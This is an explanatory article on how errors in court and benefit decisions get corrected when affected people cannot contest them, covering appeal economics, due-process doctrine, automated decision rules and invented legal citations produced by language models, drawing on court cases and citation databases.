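# AI errors in legal and benefit decisions when the affected person cannot contest them

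## How an opponent finds errors, and what is needed for it to work

Courts, prosecutors and benefit agencies use software to help decide who owes money, who qualifies for support and who has committed a crime. Some of this software is generative AI, chiefly language models like those behind ChatGPT, which people use to draft legal arguments and sometimes rulings. Much of it is simpler, including programs that match one database against another, formulas that calculate debts, and accounting systems whose records later serve as evidence. Any of these can make errors. A language model can cite a court case that does not exist, and a badly designed formula can lead an agency to charge thousands of people for debts they do not owe.

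Mistakes in legal and benefit decisions are usually corrected when the person harmed objects. For example, a lawyer checks the cases the other side relies on, or a claimant appeals against an agency's calculation. Many people cannot do this because they have no lawyer, cannot see the data behind the decision, or do not know that a computer was involved. An error can then stand for years, even when anyone with the right document could have shown it in an afternoon.

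### Who has to find the facts

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of procedure. In an adversarial procedure, the parties find the evidence and expose each other's errors, and a neutral judge decides between them. Courts in England and the United States mostly work this way. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or official is responsible for finding the facts, regardless of what the parties present. Criminal courts in France and Germany tend to work this way, as do many benefit agencies.

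Real systems combine investigation by officials with challenge by the affected person. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man whose disability benefit came up for review in 1972. State agency officials gathered evidence from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then sent him their provisional conclusion, with reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. They still relied on him to point out their errors.

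Adversarial procedure relies on the parties' self-interest to expose errors. The law and economics scholar Shavell (2003) observes in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* that accuracy can have negative value to a party. A plaintiff, for example, may want to hide facts or exaggerate a loss. Whoever gains from an error has little reason to mention it, so the judge depends on the person who loses by it to point it out. Two legal rules increase that dependence. The first is the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and to lose if the proof fails. The second is default, which is a loss or adverse finding that follows because a person did not respond. If an agency sends a notice to an old address, the person's failure to reply can count against them as much as a bad argument would.

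An inquisitorial official should in principle catch errors that no party raises. That takes time, access to the underlying data and some readiness to doubt it. An official who treats a computer's output as an established fact does not check it for errors.

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that relying on the parties to identify errors can save the state money. A state could make every first decision more accurate by hiring better judges and holding longer hearings, but it would pay for that in every case. It pays for an appeal only when somebody brings one. If people who have suffered an error tend to know it, and a higher court can confirm it, appeals will be concentrated on the wrong decisions and the state can correct them cheaply. The higher court could not pick out those cases by itself, because it has no information about a case's prospects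 until it begins to examine it (Shavell, 2010, *On the Design of the Appeals Process*).

### Six steps from error to correction

The argument works only if the person with the information can act on it. Between a wrong decision and its correction lie six steps:

1. **Notice.** The person learns that someone has made a decision about them.
2. **Suspicion.** The person comes to think that the decision may be wrong.
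3. **Means to check.** The person can obtain the data, the rule or the cited case, and can make sense of it.
4. **Formal challenge.** The person files an appeal, objection or defence, in time and in the right form.
5. **A hearing able to find the error.** Someone with the power to change the decision examines the point at which it went wrong.
6. **Correction of similar cases.** The court or agency looks for other people whom the same fault has harmed.

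The early steps draw on a classic paper in the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980). It describes three changes that turn an experience into a legal claim. *Naming* means recognising the experience as an injury, *blaming* means holding a person or organisation at fault, and *claiming* means asking them for a remedy. The paper's example is a shipyard worker who has installed insulation for ten years and takes it for granted that he will have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became a ground for compensation only after workers like him stopped seeing their condition as normal.

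Unlike asbestosis, the injury from a benefit decision is often obvious, because the money stops. The person may still not see the mistake behind it, so notice and suspicion are separate steps here. The distinction matters most with computers, because someone who trusts the machine more than their own records will look for the fault in those records. Felstiner and colleagues report that people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury or to complain about it.

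Most potential disputes, they argue, disappear at these early stages, before any court could count them. Fee waivers, small claims courts and legal aid help people who have already recognised a wrong and decided to pursue it. They conclude that if poorer and less educated people drop out earlier, such help may add to the advantage of those who remain. Finding a lawyer does not guarantee a challenge either. In Stewart Macaulay's study of consumer complaints, which they cite, lawyers typically persuaded clients that a grievance was not serious or not worth pursuing.

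One of their stories is relevant to the sixth step. A woman in Chicago said on television that she had won damages from the police for strip-searching her over a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories. Her victory gave other people grounds for suspicion, but they heard about it from a broadcaster, and no court had tried to find them.

The steps need not happen in order. According to *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a synthesis of 572 articles that use or refer to the naming, blaming and claiming framework, the institutions around people and the audiences with whom they negotiate a problem do much to determine whether it moves to the next step. A claimant who asks for the data and gets no answer may well go back to believing the agency was right.

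### When an appeal is worth its cost

Even a person who suspects an error and can check it has to decide whether to fight. In Shavell's 1995 model a person appeals if

*chance of winning × stake > cost of appealing.*

Suppose an appeal over a $600 benefit payment has a 0.7 chance of success if the decision was wrong and a 0.1 chance if it was right. The appeal is then worth 0.7 × $600 = $420 to a wrongly treated person and 0.1 × $600 = $60 to a rightly treated one. If appealing costs $100, only the wrongly treated people appeal. Shavell calls this separation, and it means the appeal body sees the wrong decisions without having to search for them. If appealing costs $500, nobody appeals and no errors are corrected.

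The state can adjust the cost of appealing with a fee or a subsidy. Under the condition in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996), the cost after any fee or subsidy must fall between the two expected returns, which here are $60 and $420. If appealing cost only $20, everyone who lost would appeal. An $80 fee would restore the sorting. If appealing cost $500, no one would appeal without a subsidy of more than $80. The cost includes lost wages, travel and hours on the telephone, so an appeal with no filing fee can still be too expensive.

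Edward Schwartz criticised the assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed. If only wronged people appeal, a judge could infer this and rule for every appellant. But then rightly treated people would start appealing too, and an appeal would no longer show that someone had been wronged. Shavell replied that judges do not reason this way in practice, because procedure confines them to the trial record.

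For people facing a computer, a more damaging assumption in Shavell's model is that they can tell whether an error occurred. He lists this among the model's limits. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) focuses on the parties' beliefs and finds that if they are pessimistic enough, appeal courts will correct few errors. In the $600 example, a wrongly treated person whose real chance of winning is 0.7, but who puts it at 0.15, values the appeal at $90 and won't bring it if it costs $100. Someone who has seen only the final figure from a program has no obvious basis for a better estimate.

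Small stakes can deter even people who judge their chances correctly from suing. Shavell gives an example from accident law. Each victim loses $1,000, suing costs the victim $3,000, and defending costs the injurer $2,000. A precaution costing $10 would cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent. Victims don't sue, so injurers don't take the precaution, and the expected cost to society is $100 per potential accident. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution and the expected cost would fall to $70, including legal bills. An agency that could fix a faulty program cheaply is in much the same position as the injurer, because the mistake may cost a great deal in total and still not be worth one claimant's while to fight.

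The possibility of appeal also affects how much care goes into the first decision. In another of Shavell's examples, an error does $500,000 of harm if it stands. An appeal costs $150,000 and reverses the error four times in five, so the expected cost of an error falls to $250,000. A state that can count on appeals should therefore spend less on preventing errors at the start. If nobody then appeals, each error costs twice what the state allowed for. Officials who know that nobody will appeal also lack an incentive to be careful, since the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to decide more carefully, according to Shavell (2006) in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*.

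### What is left after five steps

The chances of getting through the first five steps multiply, because each chance applies only to the people who got through the step before. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 wrong decisions under two sets of chances. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Step | Chance, hard to contest | Decisions remaining | Chance, easier to contest | Decisions remaining |
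|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.9 | 900 | 0.98 | 980 |
| Suspicion | 0.5 | 450 | 0.9 | 882 |
| Means to check | 0.3 | 135 | 0.9 | 794 |
| Formal challenge | 0.5 | 67.5 | 0.9 | 714 |
| Hearing finds the error | 0.8 | 54 | 0.9 | 643 |

In the harder case, 946 of the 1,000 errors go uncorrected, although no single step looks hopeless. Even in the easier case, more than a third do. How much a reform helps depends a good deal on which step it improves. In the harder case, a perfect hearing would raise the number of corrections from 54 to 67 or 68. Giving people the means to check, so that the chance at that step rose from 0.3 to 0.9, would raise it to 162. Help from a lawyer can improve the chances at several steps at once.

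These numbers also show how easily appeal statistics can be misread. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that the affected people formally challenge, and among these 1,000 people it is under 7 percent. The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that change as a result, and here it is 80 percent. The low appeal rate does not show that claimants are satisfied. Nor does the high overturn rate show that four in five of all the agency's decisions are wrong, because it does not directly measure errors in the decisions that nobody challenged. Shavell puts the share of American court appeals that fail at about three-quarters, a figure that likewise excludes people who never appealed.

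The table stops before the sixth step, which can matter more than the others when one fault affects many decisions. Suppose the same fault has harmed 50 people, each with the 5.4 percent chance of success from the harder case. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them wins is about 94 percent. They may not be independent, because an agency that withholds its data usually withholds it from everybody. The agency can correct all 50 decisions if it treats that one success as a sign of a general fault, but if it just pays the winner and closes the file, the decisions against the other 49 people remain uncorrected.

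### The party that has done it before

Agencies and companies go through these steps far more often than the people they deal with. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter's 1974 paper, builds a theory of litigation on that difference. It divides parties into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. The spouse in a divorce, the injured driver and the accused are one-shotters, while the insurer, the prosecutor and the finance company are repeat players. A repeat player typically has little at stake in any one case and has the money to pursue its long-run interests.

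Repeat players have several advantages. They write the standard contract and keep the records that later become evidence. They have ready access to specialists and can start each new case at little cost. They also get to know the court staff. Galanter quotes a study of one court where the clerk scheduled cases to suit the heaviest users and was more willing to believe a creditor he knew than an unfamiliar debtor. Repeat players can also settle the cases they expect to lose and litigate those they expect to win, which shifts precedent in their favour.

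That last tactic could hide a faulty program for a long time, because an agency that concedes whenever a claimant has found the fault will never face a ruling on the program itself. Galanter noted that welfare clients are not pure one-shotters, since they are due another cheque next month, but they have the resources for at most one attempt at litigation. He added in a footnote that the most successful repeat players are perhaps those "whose antagonists opt for resignation."

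Galanter called his essay speculative, and scholars still disagreed about it 25 years later. According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs*, a large body of research confirms that repeat players are relatively successful. But *A Classic at 25* (1999) argues that it was still unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead in litigation, and that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is what matters. Win rates may also be the wrong measure, because they cover only disputes that reached a court and leave out the people who gave up at the second or third step.

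### Waiting for complaints or searching for faults

Legislatures that supervise agencies face a similar choice between relying on the people affected and looking for problems themselves. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called these "fire alarm" and "police patrol" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this method as centralised, active, direct and costly, and list its tools as reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system through which citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms can be more efficient, and that a Congress which rarely patrols has not necessarily abandoned its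 duty.

Their argument about legislatures is the same as Shavell's about court appeals, and it has the same weakness. Oversight that relies on complaints works when the people harmed are organised and informed. When they are not, a lack of complaints can mean either that the agency has no faults or that the people it harms cannot identify them. Oversight that actively looks for faults, such as a random audit, can distinguish the two cases, but someone has to pay for it even when it finds nothing.

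### How much procedure the law requires

The U.S. Constitution sets a minimum standard by barring government from taking away a person's benefits without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency could stop welfare payments. The recipient was entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to speak and confront witnesses, a lawyer if they had retained one, and an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing and gave reasons. Eldridge, the man with the disability benefit, wanted the same before his payments ended, but the Court refused by six votes to two.

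The decision gave courts a test that they still use to settle how much procedure a situation calls for. They weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would take.

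The Court reasoned that wrongly stopping disability benefits would probably do less harm than wrongly stopping welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. The risk of error seemed modest to the Court because these decisions usually rely on routine reports by medical specialists. Holding a hearing before benefits stopped for everyone who asked would cost too much for what it added, and Eldridge could still have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won.

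The Court relied partly on the fact that recipients received reasons, had full access to the information the agency had used, and could respond to it before the payments stopped. Those are the first three of the six steps. A program that issues only a result removes all three, and the same test could then lead to the opposite ruling. Software also changes the costs the test weighs. An extra hearing costs money for each claimant, whereas a check of a program's rules costs money once and covers every decision made under them. But a court applies the test only when someone sues. Eldridge did, and he had a lawyer when the government, after losing in two lower courts, took the case to the Supreme Court.

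### Why automated rules repeat one error

If 100 officials each decide 200 claims and one of them misreads a regulation, at most 200 decisions go wrong. A supervisor can notice the error because other officials decide similar claims differently. If a programmer makes the same misreading while writing software that decides all 20,000 claims, every claim to which the rule applies goes wrong in the same way. An official who compares a doubtful result with others will find that they agree.

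Once someone has found such a fault, one change to the program stops it, but finding it is harder. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that people cannot meaningfully contest a government action unless they can see the reasons and assumptions behind it and know which official or institution is responsible. Caputo writes that US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", but still thinks AI could let courts and the public examine large administrative records far more cheaply. That would give a benefit claimant better means to check a decision, provided the agency released the records.

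### Why language models invent citations

An invented citation, which many lawyers call a hallucinated citation, is a reference produced by a language model to a case or quotation that does not exist. It results from the way language models ordinarily write, which is by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a huge body of training text. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A model that has learned this pattern can fill in every part with something plausible.

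A language model writes a citation by generating likely words, without looking the case up. Those words are usually correct for a famous case, because the training text repeats them so often. The model still produces a complete, well-formed reference for an obscure point of law, even though the training text may contain little or nothing about it. Developers can connect the model to a legal database, which prevents many invented citations, but the model may still cite a real case for something the judge never decided.

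*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that language models perform markedly better on prominent, much-cited courts than on lesser-known ones. They probably also perform worse on local courts and benefit tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer.

Anyone with a legal database and some training can check a citation in a minute or two. Owens and colleagues studied whether lay people check at all, using 153 Reddit accounts by people who had taken legal advice from AI and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked a Reddit community before acting. Most accounts mentioned no checking. Some writers may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical. Still, the finding fits the position of self-represented litigants, who conduct a case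 without a lawyer ("pro se" in the United States, "litigants in person" in Britain). They can encounter an invented citation in a document that a chatbot drafted for them or in one that the other side's lawyer filed.

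## Invented citations in cases with self-represented litigants

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions about false material from AI, most of them involving people representing themselves. Much less evidence exists about self-represented people who have to answer an invented citation filed by the other side.

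### Who files them

Most of the figures come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on false material from generative AI. The material is usually an invented case, but it can also be a false quotation or a real case cited for something the judge never decided. Charlotin generally leaves out allegations, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. In many entries, the court or tribunal only issued a warning.

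The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026. It listed 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries in October 2025 to find out which lawyers were filing this material. She reported in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers. She also found that self-represented litigants outnumbered lawyers, by 160 cases to 114. A year later Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries in a new download and found that cases in both groups had grown about fivefold, so the split had hardly changed.

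Self-represented people make up a larger share in Canada. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former commercial litigator who is now building a citation checker, searched published Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found 111 that flagged a total of at least 211 non-existent cases (*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, 2026). Of these decisions, 7 were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 87 of the 111, a self-represented litigant had filed the false material. In 29 of the 111, the court did not establish that the false cases came from AI.

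The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of UK cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reports that 45 percent of the entries are from the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal. In 18 percent of entries, the filer's status is mixed or unclear.

| Count | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
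|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 274 in these two groups | 160 (58%) | 114 (42%) |
| United States, October 2026 (Vaquill) | 1,492 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) |
| Canada, March 2026 (Macintosh Zheng) | 111 | 87 (78%) | not given |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 (Lee) | 100 | 64 (64%) | 18 (18%) |

### Why these are counts of detections

A case enters the database only after someone has noticed the false citation, a judge has written about it, and Charlotin or one of his contacts has found the decision. His coverage of the United States is strongest because American court records are easier to get. None of these counts include invented citations that nobody noticed. The record of detected citations is also incomplete, since 54 of the 111 Canadian decisions mention false cases without identifying them.

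The counts also don't give an error rate for self-represented people, because nobody knows how many of their filings in the database's courts contain citations, or how many AI helped to write. Lee warns readers not to take his percentages as comparative rates of error.

Differences in detection alone could produce the American split. Suppose self-represented people and lawyers each file 1,000 documents with an invented citation, and someone catches 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. The database would show 600 cases from self-represented people and 400 from lawyers, which is close to the real proportions, even though both groups made the same number of errors. Detection may well differ in this direction, because a self-represented litigant who sues a company or a public body will usually face a lawyer who can look up the cases. A lawyer whose opponent is self-represented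 faces someone who probably can't, so the errors most likely to be missing from the database are those that lawyers made against self-represented people.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. His view is fair if courts catch most invented citations, but his data cannot show whether they do.

His quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 about halfway through the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, but some of it may be due to the time decisions can take to reach him. Errors may also be shifting from invented cases to real cases cited for the wrong point, which are harder to notice. That would lower the count without making filings much more reliable.

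### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Self-represented people are also bringing more cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33 percent of these cases before ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and 16.94 percent afterwards. Their share was almost flat before the release, then grew by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.30 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. They filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, while the number of cases with lawyers fell by 3 percent.

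To see whether AI had a part in this, Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. All came from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases or in a broad category called "other statutory", where the rise was steepest. Nobody had asked the plaintiffs whether they used AI, so the study relies on three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing:

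- sentences that vary less in length;
- more of the words that language models use unusually often;
- a more varied vocabulary.

The study ranks each complaint on each feature and flags it as AI-consistent if its average rank is above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed, so the increase in the flagged share is the useful measure. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs had written freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

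The flagged share rose from quarter to quarter closely in line with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users, which gives the method some support. It also rose under a looser threshold, by 15.4 points, and a stricter one, by 10.3 points. But the flag cannot establish that any particular plaintiff used AI, and such methods can be fragile. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that another detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same Californian complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own method partly on filings from Charlotin's database and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026.

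The complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged looked more like a lawyer's work. The freely written ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8 percent against 39.0 percent). Plaintiffs in both groups rarely won a judgment, and the difference in win rates was too small to be meaningful.

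None of this shows that AI harmed anyone's case. People who could not have written a complaint without a chatbot may have weaker claims than people who would have filed anyway, and those claims would tend to fail however they were drafted. Flagged complaints came more often from people new to the sample (79.4 percent against 70.2 percent), which is consistent with this explanation but also with others.

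Timing may also explain part of the gap. The flagged share grew over the period, so flagged cases tend to be recent, and a recent case that has already ended was likely dismissed quickly by a judge. A count of citations also can't show whether the cited cases exist, so it is unclear whether invented citations contributed to the dismissals.

Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that the link between ChatGPT and the rise in filings is also only an association. The rise remained after adjustments for the court district, the type of case and the pandemic year, but other things changed after 2022. Self-represented plaintiffs' share of immigration and Social Security cases fell, although the same chatbots were available to them.

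### How often ChatGPT invents a case

Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tried to measure the error rate directly in *Who Checks the Citations?* They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, the version a self-represented person is likely to use. The prompts asked for documents similar to those in which courts had found invented citations, and the models produced more than 8,000 citations in all.

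The researchers looked up every citation in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and in Westlaw, a commercial database. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. They did not count real cases that did not support the argument, so their rates are a minimum.

Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one invented case at the GPT-4o rate, and about a 49 percent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster, so the real chances would be lower, but one invented case can be enough to get a litigant into trouble.

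Newer models also included more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases may fit the argument better, but they take longer to check.

Liu and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not solve the problem, but they tested only OpenAI models released by the end of 2025. This leaves out the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released in 2026 and every model from Anthropic, Google and other developers. Charlotin's figures began to fall in 2026, after the last tested model came out, so he could be right that the fall is due to better models even though the Princeton results were accurate for their time.

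### Filing an invented citation and facing one

The main risk for a self-represented person who files an invented citation is that the court or the other side will notice it. In a case against Governors State University in Illinois, neither the defence lawyers nor the judge could find a decision that the plaintiff had cited. The judge reminded the plaintiff that Rule 11 applies to people without lawyers too. This federal rule requires whoever signs a filing to make sure it has a basis in law. Other litigants who filed invented citations have had to pay the other side's costs.

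A disclosure rule does little to help these litigants. The Federal Court of Canada requires parties to disclose that they used generative AI, and Ontario requires them to certify that every case they cite is authentic. Macintosh Zheng points out that someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent cases will sign the certificate in good faith.

For a self-represented litigant who receives a document with invented citations, the danger is instead that nobody notices them. The litigant has the document, so the first of the six steps is complete, but suspecting a problem is harder. An invented case looks like any other, and a lay reader has more reason to trust a lawyer's letter or brief than a chatbot's answer.

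In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, a small Canadian dispute from April 2025, Ms. Simpson represented herself and cited four cases that did not exist, one of them for the exact opposite of the real legal rule. The company's owner, who also had no lawyer, tried to understand her submissions and did his own legal research, which the tribunal member called "an utter waste of his time." The tribunal member asked how a self-represented party could respond to a convincing argument based on a case that is impossible to find, and awarded the company 500 Canadian dollars. The tribunal member recognised the problem in that dispute, but in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, invented cases got into a judge's order.

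How easily a litigant can check a citation also depends on the country. Canada has CanLII, a free database with generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists. American courts can't assume that checking is this easy. CourtListener is free but incomplete, so a case missing from it may still be real. Commercial databases would often settle the question, but a single search can cost as much as $100.

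No one has published a count of how often self-represented people face invented citations from lawyers. Charlotin's database has a column for the party that used AI, but none for whether the other side had a lawyer.

### Who notices the error

There are also no systematic data on who finds invented citations, opponents or judges. Charlotin's database has no column for this either. Pfefferkorn included cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the problem, but did not separate them. The Canadian count covers decisions in which a court flagged a false case, however the court learned of it.

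Individual entries show that sometimes the judge finds the error and sometimes the opponent does. In an Israeli case from May 2025, the judge searched the internet and legal databases for a statute that the prosecution had cited and found that it did not exist. In another Israeli case, the defendant said that the plaintiff's citations came from AI, and the court agreed. Someone could read the decisions and record who found each error, much as Pfefferkorn did with the size of law firms. This would still miss errors that neither side nor the judge found, but it would show how much courts rely on the opponent to find them.

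For now, the best evidence of that reliance comes from judges who have complained that the opponent did not do the job.

### A duty to check the other side's citations

The complaints began with *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2025. The plaintiff's lawyer had used ChatGPT and other tools to improve his briefs without checking the results. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, fined him $10,000 and referred him to the state bar, LawNext reported.

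The court also held that the appeal was frivolous, which would normally give the defendants a good claim to their legal fees, but it refused to award them. The defendants' lawyers had not told the court about the fabricated citations and seemed to have learned of them only when the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain himself.

Other judges have since been more explicit about the duty to check an opponent's citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* collects several examples. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge discovered the invented cases herself after the hearing. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not looked at the cases in the brief he was answering. The judge did not punish him, but she wrote that lawyers on both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations and that the court should not be "the last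 line of defense." Federal judges in Texas and Mississippi have told lawyers much the same.

In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a New York appeal, the justices asked two lawyers why they had not reported false citations in an opponent's brief. One replied that the point was not her client's issue. Presiding Justice Hector LaSalle told them, "We rely on the bar so much in what we do," and said he had turned to the other side's papers expecting a warning.

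In March 2026 another division of the California Court of Appeal made a client bear the consequences of his lawyer's failure to notice invented citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes the case, a dispute between former partners over shared custody of a dog. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, replied without noticing they were invented, then repeated both in a proposed order, a draft ruling that one party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. The trial court adopted it. When Torres Campos appealed, the appeal court agreed that relying on the invented cases was an error, but held that he had given up the right to complain because his own lawyer had put them in the draft.

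A lawyer's duty to catch an opponent's invented citations is still unsettled. None of these courts fined a lawyer merely for missing one, but they have criticised lawyers, withheld fees and, in the dog case, refused to correct an error. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope." Checking also costs money. Even with software that checks citations in bulk, a lawyer has to work out which apparent errors are real, and the client pays for that time on points that may not matter to the case.

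A duty to check the other side's work also depends on there being a lawyer to perform it.

| Who files the invented citation | Who is on the other side | Lawyer expected to check the other side's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented person | Party with a lawyer | Opposing lawyer |
| Lawyer | Party with a lawyer | Opposing lawyer |
| Lawyer | Self-represented person | None |
| Self-represented person | Self-represented person | None |

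In the first row, the opposing lawyer's check protects the court and that lawyer's own client. It may also help the person who filed the citation, if the lawyer points out the mistake early enough for them to withdraw it. In the third row, the rule that lawyers must verify their own citations is meant to protect the self-represented person, but the opposing lawyer has already broken it. A government lawyer did so in the North Carolina case of *Fivehouse*. Unless the self-represented person finds the error, only the judge and the judge's staff can catch it.

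In the dog custody ruling, the court refused to help because a lawyer had breached her duty. That reason would not apply to a litigant without a lawyer, but courts commonly expect self-represented litigants to follow the same procedural rules as everyone else, and those rules often require a party to object to an error when it happens. A court that applied them strictly could hold that a litigant who failed to recognise an invented case had lost the right to complain about it.

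## Court orders that relied on invented cases

A judge can still reject an invented citation in a lawyer's brief. Once the judge signs an order that relies on it, the losing party has to obey the order or persuade a court to overturn it. Nimat Shahid had to get such an order overturned in a Georgia divorce case.

### The order in *Shahid v. Esaam*

Shahid and her husband, Sufyan Esaam, separated in July 2021, and she says she then moved to Texas. He filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified her by publication, which usually means a notice in a local newspaper. Courts allow this when the person suing has genuinely searched for the other party and failed to find them. The court granted the divorce in July 2022.

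In October 2023 Shahid asked the trial court to reopen the divorce case. She argued that Esaam had not searched for her properly, so the court never had authority over her. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, answered with a brief that cited seven cases. None of them appears to exist, according to the Georgia Court of Appeals opinion, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). After a hearing, the trial court relied on two of the seven cases in its order refusing to reopen the divorce.

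Shahid then had to ask the Court of Appeals for permission to appeal, which it granted. She pointed out in her brief that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch did not address this in the brief for Esaam, which had 15 case citations. Seven were to invented cases, and four were to real cases unrelated to the argument. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request for Esaam's legal fees on appeal, although Georgia courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute Lynch relied on does not allow such fees.

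On 30 June 2025 the Court of Appeals cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow, payable to Shahid. The court did not decide whether Esaam had searched properly, so that question was still open nearly three years after the divorce, and Shahid could argue it again at the new hearing.

Her appeal would probably have failed if the order had cited real cases, even if its findings about Esaam's search had been just as bad. The record contained no transcript of the hearing, and without one a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the non-existent cases rebutted that presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself.

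The Court of Appeals cannot hear new evidence or settle disputed facts, and it made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted the invented cases into the order. It did note that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch and that she had already cited both cases in her brief.

The court also did not find that anyone had used AI. It said only that the irregularities suggested it. In a footnote, the court compared the share of bad citations in Lynch's appeal brief, 73 percent, with research in which general-purpose language models gave false answers at least 75 percent of the time. That comparison is weak because the models in the research were answering questions about what courts had decided, not citing cases in a brief. A chatbot seems more likely than a lawyer to have made up the seven cases, but the court had no direct evidence either way.

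### How one side comes to write the order

American trial judges often save time by having a lawyer for one side, usually the winner, write a proposed order. For example, Butte County Superior Court (2025) in California ruled on a motion and told the plaintiff to submit "a form of order consistent with this ruling" within two weeks. The other side can usually review the draft and object, and the judge can edit it before signing.

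Some proposed orders only record what the judge has already announced. Others contain pages of legal reasoning, so the winner's lawyer writes the court's explanation of why the winner was right. A judge who agrees with the result may have little reason to look up each case the order cites.

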